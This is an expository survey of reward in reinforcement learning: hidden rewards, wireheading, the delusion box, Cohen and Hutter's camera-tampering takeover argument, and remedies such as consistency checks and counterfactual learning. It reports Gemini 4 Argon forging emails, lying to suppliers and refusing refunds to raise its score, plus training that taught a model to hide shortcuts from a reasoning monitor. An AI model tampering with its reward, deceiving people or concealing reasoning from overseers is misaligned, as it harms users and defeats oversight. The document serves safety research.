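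Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

If a supervisor shows the lever agent its reward after the first pull and then leaves, the agent already knows the colour and can still earn an average of 8.6, the same as if the supervisor had stayed. But it has to treat the later rewards as missing, because if it recorded each one as 0, its estimate of the better lever would fall with every pull.

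Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this mistake on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. It could ask for monitoring at any step, but lost 0.2 each time, and it saw its reward only if it asked. The best policy is to water the plants correctly and never ask, but the robot has to ask for a while to learn this.

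A robot that counted hidden rewards as 0 kept asking for monitoring all the time, because watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. A second version learned only from steps with visible rewards, and it kept asking whenever it watered a plant. A third learned to predict the reward from the situation and used its predictions when the reward was hidden. It soon stopped asking and learned the best policy.

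An agent may also fail to look for its reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button.

Many learning methods are optimistic, meaning they treat an untried option as excellent until experience shows otherwise. In the corridor, an optimistic agent takes the nearer, smaller coin, sees no reward and learns nothing, so it still rates both coins as excellent and keeps taking the small one forever. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by making the agent regularly seek out the combination of situation and action it has tried least, even if the action looks bad. The agent does this less often as it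 gains experience, and it eventually finds the best policy, provided every reward is visible under some circumstances and the monitor never shows a false one.

Some rewards can never be observed. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. They propose that the agent should assume the worst about any reward it can't observe, so it should take the gold, even if the chest is there.

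This rule could make the agent give up too soon, because at first it can't tell a reward that is hard to observe from one that is impossible to observe. Their method therefore switches between two plans. One maximises reward while assuming the worst about rewards the agent has never seen. The other drops that assumption and tries to observe as many unseen rewards as possible. They prove that the number of steps the agent needs to come close to the best worst-case policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

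Assuming the worst is unnecessary if hidden rewards resemble visible ones. The neural network that Mohammedalamen and Bowling used to predict rewards could sometimes apply what it had learned to places where the robot never saw a reward, but it also applied some lessons too broadly. For example, a robot that learned to water real plants in a monitored room might then water plastic ones next door. To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained several predictors, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar situations, and improved the policy's average result under the most pessimistic of them.

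### Rewards that depend on unseen states

An agent can have a goal that concerns parts of the world it doesn't observe, such as the health of people in a distant country. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that such goals can be impossible to learn, even when no mistake is permanent. Suppose the world has two states that look identical, and only one of them earns reward. The agent can take two actions, and it has two hypotheses about which of them leads to the rewarded state. The right action depends on which hypothesis is true, but nothing the agent does can give it evidence about that.

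Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own expectation of it leaves the expected reward of every policy unchanged but can conceal a failure. If the lever agent never learns the colour, it expects 0.5 from either lever. No agent could do better as measured by these expectations, so its regret is 0, even though it loses four lamps in every episode compared with an agent that knows the colour.

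Kosoy's solution is to define a state as the probabilities of all future observations, given any actions the agent might take. Two situations with the same probabilities count as one state and must have the same reward. If a coin toss decides between two states, the combination must have the average of their rewards, because the agent can't distinguish it from a single state with averaged probabilities. The reward must also be continuous, so that the probabilities of observations in the very distant future have little effect on it.

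Kosoy proved that for every reward function of this kind, the agent can perform an experiment that is certain to end and that gives an estimate, correct on average, of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment may reduce the reward the agent goes on to get. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the result, but doing so sets off the machinery and ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any.

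An agent may need such experiments even if it can see everything around it. Kosoy describes a robot that has to sort balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but it has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. For cases like this, Kosoy proved a limit on the agent's regret, assuming that the experiments don't take too long on average and that no action does permanent damage.

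The definition excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet, which will destroy the robot. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, then "destroyed, and the person lived" and "destroyed, and the person died" are the same state. Both outcomes must have the same reward, so the robot can't take into account whether its sacrifice would work.

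### Reward in the update rule

Most trained neural networks don't have to work out their rewards from observations, because an update rule uses the rewards for them. The simplest such rule is the policy gradient. After each episode, it changes the network's parameters θ as follows:

new θ = θ + α × R × Σ[t] ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

R is the return, α is a small number that sets the size of the change, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, given the history hₜ. ∇ is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. A high return makes the actions in an episode much more likely, and a return of 0 changes nothing. R appears in the update, but the policy π receives only hₜ, which doesn't have to include any reward.

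Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and pulls the left lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Each episode is one pull, the designer wants green, θ starts at 0 and α is 1. If the agent pulls left and the green lamp lights, R is 1 and θ rises by 1 − p, or 0.5, so p rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. If the agent pulls right and the green lamp lights, θ falls by p. A red lamp has no effect. The average change per pull is

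0.9 × p(1 − p) − 0.1 × p(1 − p) = 0.8p(1 − p),

which is always positive, so the agent comes to pull left almost every time. It has learned this without receiving a reward or even seeing the lamps.

More elaborate methods often train a second network to predict the return, then compare each episode's actual return with the prediction. This network learns directly from the rewards, but the policy still doesn't receive them as inputs. In many systems the two networks share parameters, so the rewards also affect how the policy processes its observations.

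### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained with policy-gradient methods generally do not "want" reward, though people often say they do. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. To test an agent trained to light the green lamp, we could offer it one lever that lights the green lamp and earns a reward of 0, and a second that lights the red lamp and earns a reward of 1. A reward optimizer would pull the second lever.

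In Turner's main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later discover that the button causes these changes. But training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not about the button, so Turner sees no reason why this discovery would make the robot want to press it.

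One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people care about many other things.

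According to some theorems, a learning method will eventually find the policy with the highest return, so the agent would learn to press the button if that produced the highest return. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent tries every action. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, and an agent that has never pressed the button hasn't received the reward that would reinforce pressing it.

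Turner also concludes more broadly that we should think of reward as a tool for shaping an agent, not as a statement of how good outcomes are. Potential-based shaping gives this view some support, because a designer can use very different rewards to teach the same best policy. But a designer choosing between reward functions still needs a standard for deciding which policy is best, and that standard is a utility function, whether or not the agent adopts it.

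Turner's argument shows that we can't infer what an agent is pursuing from a high return in training. It is weaker evidence that the agent isn't pursuing reward, since the goals consistent with a high return include reward itself. Turner accepts that trained agents may care about reward to some extent, as some people seem to. He also notes that varied training could favour this, because solving mazes and writing sonnets take different skills, but thinking about reward could help an agent learn both.

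One commenter on the essay agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but was sceptical that they would depart from seeking reward in the particular ways Turner expected. They noted that training is typically a search for policies that achieve a lot of reward.

The answer also depends on the agent's design. AIXI would choose the red lamp in the test above as soon as it had learned how much reward each lever gives. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward but doubts that real trained systems become like it. Other planners search for actions that lead to states with a high value, which a network estimates from past rewards. If reward always came with green in training, the network's estimate for green might stay high after the rewards had moved to red, and the planner would choose green until further training corrected the estimate.

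### Showing the agent its reward

Some researchers suspect that an agent is more likely to pursue reward if it receives the reward as an input. They compare the reward input to a light in the corner of a person's vision that comes on whenever the person does something that will lead to more descendants. Evolution had little chance to make people care directly about how many descendants they have, because our ancestors had no such concept. If our ancestors had seen such a light, people might have evolved to care about the light itself.

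The networks that learn from reward within an episode suggest that this can happen in a simple form. Suppose one of them has learned to follow its reward input because the wanted colour varied between training episodes. If the designer then wants green but a faulty sensor sends a 1 for every red lamp, the network will pursue red, and so behave like a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

A network that trained only on green could have the same reward input and ignore it. So it matters whether following the input helped during training, not just whether the network had one. To test larger agents, researchers could train two copies on the same tasks, show only one of them its rewards, and then give both a choice between the reward and the task.

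A designer who hides the reward may reduce this risk but loses the benefits of learning within an episode. If the goal never changes, the update rule can do all the learning, and the finished agent doesn't need to see a reward. If the goal can change after training, the agent needs some information about the change, though an instruction or a card might provide it instead of a reward.

### Models that reason about their scores

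Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about grades, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore reason about how someone will score it even if it never receives the score. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed how this earlier training would change his conclusions.

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, found an example when it had Google's Gemini 4 Argon run a simulated vending machine business. The model's score was its final bank balance. According to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a Russian news report, Argon reasoned that it should ignore a customer's request for a refund on a faulty product because paying would lower its score. It also forged confirmation emails and lied to suppliers.

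This shows a model considering its score when it decides how to act. It doesn't show that the model values the score more than the task, because a business that cares only about profit would also refuse the refund. A better test would make the score and the task conflict, for example by having the model earn money that it knows won't count toward its score.

Models can also think about who might be watching. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Argon is much more aware than earlier Gemini models of when it is being evaluated. In one case, it decided against hijacking a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. An agent with this motive might behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, whether or not it cares about reward.

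Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that another model could detect cheating far better by reading this reasoning than by looking only at actions and answers. But training can change what a model writes about its shortcuts without stopping it from taking them.

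Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the scoring took the model's written reasoning into account. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

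If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

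The update rule could explain this result even if the model didn't know how its reasoning was scored and wasn't trying to hide anything. If a response that openly discussed a shortcut scored lower, the update would make that whole response less likely. A response that took the shortcut silently could still score well, and the update would make it more likely. So a researcher who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether it pursues reward needs to know whether training ever scored the reasoning itself.

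## Keeping the reward signal tied to the goal

An agent that maximises reward chooses whatever leads to a high reward number, which physical events produce. On the lever machine, a lamp lights, a sensor detects its colour, a small box computes the reward, and a wire carries it to the agent. If the agent can interfere with any of these, it may get more reward that way than by doing its task. Researchers call such interference *wireheading*, after experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected eating to switch on a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

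Suppose the designer wants the green lamp lit, and somebody adds a lever that doesn't light any lamp but makes the box send a reward of 1. Pulling the left lever has an expected reward of 0.9, so the agent pulls the new lever every time and never lights the green lamp. A better predictive model wouldn't help, because the agent's predictions are already correct.

### Where the reward is computed

Sutton and Barto's rule is that whatever mechanism computes the reward belongs to the environment. This rule helps a designer describe a task, but it doesn't keep the agent from reaching that mechanism, because the agent acts on the environment.

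Legg and Hutter thought the most accurate framework would include a separate goal system, which would keep the reward out of the agent's control. They point out that even people can't easily give themselves the maximum reward, at least without drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. In a real machine, though, the goal system is a physical object, so the designer has to build and maintain the separation.

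Whether a reward function is safe also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the box has a camera pointed at the lamps and sends a 1 whenever the camera detects green. An agent that can only pull levers has to light the green lamp to get the 1, but an agent with a robot arm could hold a green card in front of the camera instead.

### A device that rewrites the agent's inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that can change anything they observe. Each action an agent takes has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the device. The device runs the program on whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first, it passes everything on unchanged.

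| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The reward in its percepts | Sends itself the maximum reward |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Sends itself those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next percept correctly | Sends itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Learning about its environment | Mostly leaves the device alone |

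The reward maximiser doesn't need to be certain that the device exists. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, P is the probability it gives to the device's existence, and r̄ is the average reward it expects without using it. Using the device is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full reward in a world without the device. Using it is therefore better whenever

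P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For a lever agent that already earns 0.9 per pull, this threshold is about 0.91. For one that earns 0.5, it is about 0.67.

The goal seeker can be much easier to tempt. Its utility for reaching the goal halves with every step it takes. If the real goal is ten steps away and the device can produce the right observations in three, the real goal is worth 1/1,024 and the device is worth at least P/8, so the agent uses the device once P exceeds 1/128. Replacing the reward signal with a utility function is therefore not enough if that function depends only on observations.

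The knowledge seeker avoids the device because it can learn little from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version of the agent that already plans with the true environment, and they claim only that it won't use the device consistently. They present all these results as arguments, not theorems. The knowledge seeker is also of little use to a designer who wants a particular lamp lit, because nobody can give it that goal.

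They then let the environment rewrite the agent's own program. Under simplified conditions, a reward maximiser with the device behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can always send itself a reward of 1, so it can lose reward only if something changes its program. It also needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still use its other percepts to detect danger. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker generally have to replace their observations as well, so they can no longer detect danger.

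### The screen and the camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the device. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne explain how an agent might come to pursue its input. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in an article for The Conversation.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera records as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera recorded. The two numbers have always been equal, so past data doesn't favour either explanation.

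To test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the explanation that it follows the box. From then on, the agent tries to make the camera read a high number.

The experiment had to come out this way because the agent's design uses the camera's number as the reward. The agent correctly worked out its instructions, but they differ from what the designer intended, even though the box was perfect.

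The agent may run the experiment even if it strongly doubts that the camera is what counts. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1% to the camera counting and earns 0.5 per step by honest work. It can spend one step on the paper, which earns 1 if the camera counts and 0 otherwise. That step has an expected reward of 0.01, so the agent gives up 0.49 in expected reward by running the experiment. If the camera does count, the agent gains 0.5 on every later step, an expected gain of 0.005 per step. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if more than 98 steps remain after it.

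Cohen and Hutter think that such an agent would endanger everyone. It could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids or meddling people, so it would compete with us for all the energy available. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay by Cohen, discusses the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
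- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally.
- It has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that the camera's number is what counts.
- It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win.

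The assumptions about hypotheses, learning, bias and cost are enough to conclude that the agent would run the experiment and pursue the camera's number. The claim that people couldn't stop it depends on the other two. A weak enough reward maximiser could therefore interfere with its reward without being dangerous.

One reply is that the agent may have a strong bias. Cohen accepts this for an agent that has only seen chessboards. "The world is a chess game, and winning earns reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the result. If the longer description needs 30 extra bits, AIXI's weighting makes it about a billion times less likely. In the example above, the experiment would be worthwhile only if the agent had about a billion steps left. But Cohen argues that an agent that does useful work in the real world has to model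 that world anyway, so including the camera makes the description only slightly longer.

Another approach is to make the agent maximize reward only over a short period. With 50 steps left, the agent would lose more reward by running the experiment with the paper than it would gain. Cohen has also proposed sealing the agent and a human operator in a room for the whole episode, with tripwires that end the episode if the seal is at risk. Because the agent maximizes only the reward within the episode, it gains nothing from plans that depend on the outside world. Cohen doubts many developers would accept such limits unless a law required them.

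Some designs also avoid the assumption about rational learning, for example by having the agent assume the worst about unfamiliar actions or stay close to what a person would do. Cohen worries that staying close to human behaviour would limit what an agent could achieve. Others object that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. Cohen answers that an agent repeatedly dropped into new video games can do well only by working out what earns reward in them.

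The argument is less secure where it moves from the camera to catastrophe. Cohen puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, but this figure combines guesses about laws, developers and agents that nobody has built. It is much more certain that the data can't show whether the box or the camera matters while the two agree, because this follows from the setup.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

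Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the state of that model, not directly from its observations. If q is the learned model and z a possible history of its hidden states, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ[z] P(z | h, q) u(h, z).

The agent considers every situation that could produce its observations and weights the utility of each by its probability. Suppose it values green lamps and uses a device to make itself see green. Its model includes the device, so it predicts that it will see green whatever color the lamps are. Seeing green then doesn't make green lamps more probable, so it doesn't increase the agent's expected utility.

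The device can even lower utility. Suppose a lamp switches between two colours with probability 0.01 at each step, and the agent gets utility for naming its current colour. An agent that keeps looking is always right. If it shows itself a fixed picture instead, its chance of being right falls to about 68% after 50 steps and then approaches 50%. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent has to match a variable that it can't see but can infer from two others. He proves that the agent won't use the device, because hiding those two variables would make its guesses worse.

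The agent loses this reason to keep observing its environment if the environment is perfectly predictable, because it can then work out the state without looking. Hibbard supports the general proposal with two small examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

The designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent needs a description of John Smith, perhaps with photographs, and has to find the part of its model that fits. The description might match nothing, or several things. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, the method can't work. Hibbard adds that a reward signal doesn't entirely remove the need for such knowledge, because knowing that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is itself significant knowledge about the environment.

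A description can also match the wrong thing. The lever agent's model contains both the lamp and the sensor's reading of the lamp, which nearly always agree. If "green" gets attached to the reading, the agent has a reason to use the device again. Everitt and Hutter make the same point with a utility function that counts the reward after any tampering. An agent with that function sends itself the maximum reward, even though the function is defined on states of the world.

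Another worry is that the agent's model may be inaccurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an inaccurate model causes much simpler disasters, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply is fair but incomplete, because an agent could model both the lamps and the sensor very well and still have the wrong one marked as its goal.

### Reading reward as evidence

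Hibbard's method requires the designer to describe the goal. A designer who can't do this could keep the reward signal but change how the agent interprets it. The agent can treat reward as a report, which may be false, about something else that has value, whereas a reward maximiser values reward itself.

Suppose the levers are reliable, the agent gets one pull, and it is ⅔ sure that the designer wants green. A fault in the sensor makes the box send a 1 whenever the red lamp lights, whatever the designer wants. The reward for green is still accurate. The agent knows all this.

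| Agent | Value of left (green) | Value of right (red) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | ⅔ | 1 | Right |
| Evidence reader that trusts every reward | ⅔ | 1 | Right |
| Evidence reader that allows for the fault | ⅔ | ⅓ | Left |

The reward maximiser pulls right because doing so guarantees a reward of 1. The evidence reader that allows for the fault treats this 1 as uninformative, because it would arrive whatever the designer wants. Its probability that the designer wants red therefore stays at ⅓, and it pulls left.

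The trusting evidence reader predicts that it will see a red lamp and a 1, and that it will then conclude that the designer wants red. Judged by that later belief, red is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent always values actions exactly as a reward maximiser does. Whatever reward r it receives, it keeps only the utility functions that assign r to the current state, so its expected utility is always r. Treating reward as evidence therefore makes no difference unless the agent also allows for the evidence being false.

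The direct solution is to tell the agent how its sensors can fail. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most cases, especially if nobody can read the agent's internal representation of the world. They propose a consistency check instead. The agent can calculate the probability of a reward r in a state s in two ways. Its model of the world gives B(r | s), and its beliefs about the true utility function give C(r | s). It may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal for every possible reward in every state the action might lead to.

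In the example, both give a probability of ⅔ to a 1 after green. After red, the model gives 1 and the beliefs give ⅓, so the agent may not pull right. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for the actions that pass this check, the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ[s, u] B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

Reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has no incentive to fake it but can still learn from the rewards it receives. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing some should.

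The check can also forbid a good action. Suppose the agent were ⅔ sure that the designer wanted red. Pulling right would be worth ⅔, but the model would still assign a probability of 1 to a reward of 1, while the agent's beliefs would assign it only ⅔, so the check would forbid pulling right. The agent would have to pull left, which is worth ⅓, whereas an agent that understood the fault would pull right.

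The designer has to supply a set of possible utility functions and their initial probabilities, which must fit the agent's model wherever the rewards are genuine. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out the probabilities from a few states that the designer knows give genuine rewards. In a small simulation with ten utility functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen states were enough to do this. The reward maximiser always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. Under most settings, the other agent was allowed to choose only states with genuine rewards. Their theory covers one action followed by one reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open problem.

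An agent that doubts its rewards also has a reason to avoid irreversible actions. Suppose it can weld the left lever in place, which adds 0.05 to the value of every later pull but makes it impossible to switch. If it is sure the designer wants green, it should weld the lever, because each pull is then worth 1.05 instead of 1. If it is only 90% sure, each pull of the welded lever has an expected value of 0.95. It does better to keep the lever free if it will soon find out which colour the designer wants, because it can then choose the right lever and average nearly 1 per pull.

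### Learning processes the agent can steer

An agent can sometimes choose its own goal even when the evidence it gets about that goal is accurate. Dewey's value learner has this problem if its actions affect which evidence it sees. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when the problem arises.

They describe a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. If the answer is "banker", the child will earn a reward of 10, and if it is "doctor", a reward of 1. What the child can do depends on what the parents would say:

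- If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking either gives an even chance of "banker". The child can't make "banker" more likely on average, so the process is *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career.
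- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent. This process is *riggable*.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect the average of the reward functions it may end up with, weighted by their probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if the agent derives its beliefs about its reward function only from its beliefs about the environment, using a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment.

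An agent may give up reward to rig the process. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available to a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a course of action that is certain to earn less than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. They also show that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent does choose such a course.

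Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

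### Asking what people would have said

One remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope that contains a reward function. An agent told to maximise the function that was in the envelope an hour ago can't change that function. If it is told to maximise the function that will be there in an hour, it can write its own and put it in the envelope. The designer can fix this by referring to the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but tampering won't help it learn what would otherwise have been there.

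The general method is to pick a default policy and work out which reward function the agent would have learned by following it. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. Reaching the money gave a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and each move subtracted 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so they counted her answer as the correct one.

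| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, equally likely for each parent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only if the agent hears it, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking. Without an answer, it gives each career a probability of ½ and values the money at 4.9. The counterfactual method was bound to do well here because the scoring uses the same standard. The experiment is more useful for showing that an agent may avoid learning something it can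 already predict.

### What each remedy asks of the designer

Each of these designs replaces the simple instruction to add up rewards with something that the designer must specify more carefully.

| Design | What the designer must supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from a world model | A description of what matters that fits a model the agent hasn't learned yet | It matches nothing, or matches the sensor |
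| Reward as evidence, with the consistency check | Possible utility functions, their probabilities and some honest states | The true goal is missing, or the check forbids the best action |
| Counterfactual learning | A default policy, and definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent" | The default policy asks the wrong person or too few questions |

Counterfactual learning also makes it harder to correct the agent. If the goal is what people would have written without the agent, their reactions to what it actually does don't change the goal. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer of an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance.

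Holtman tries to keep the agent correctable by changing how it plans. People can improve the agent's reward function through a terminal. The agent works out the best action in an imagined world that deliberately differs from the real one, then takes that action in the real world. For example, if nobody ever uses the terminal in the imagined world, the agent gains nothing there by blocking the terminal or influencing the person who types.

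Protecting the reward function in this way doesn't protect its inputs. If the function scores a camera's images, the agent can change what is in front of the camera without touching the function. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* makes this objection to agents with a fixed reward function in general, and argues that richer feedback, such as people's judgements of individual actions, has the same weakness, because those judgements also reach the agent through a physical process.

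With any design, the designer can check whether the goal is being met without relying on the reward. On the lever machine, a second counter with no connection to the reward could record green lamps. If the agent reports ten rewards of 1 and the counter shows no green lamps, something has gone wrong between the lamps and the agent. The counter stays useful only while it is out of the agent's reach and plays no part in training. If the designer rewards the agent for a high count, the agent has the same reason to interfere with the counter as it had to interfere with the box.
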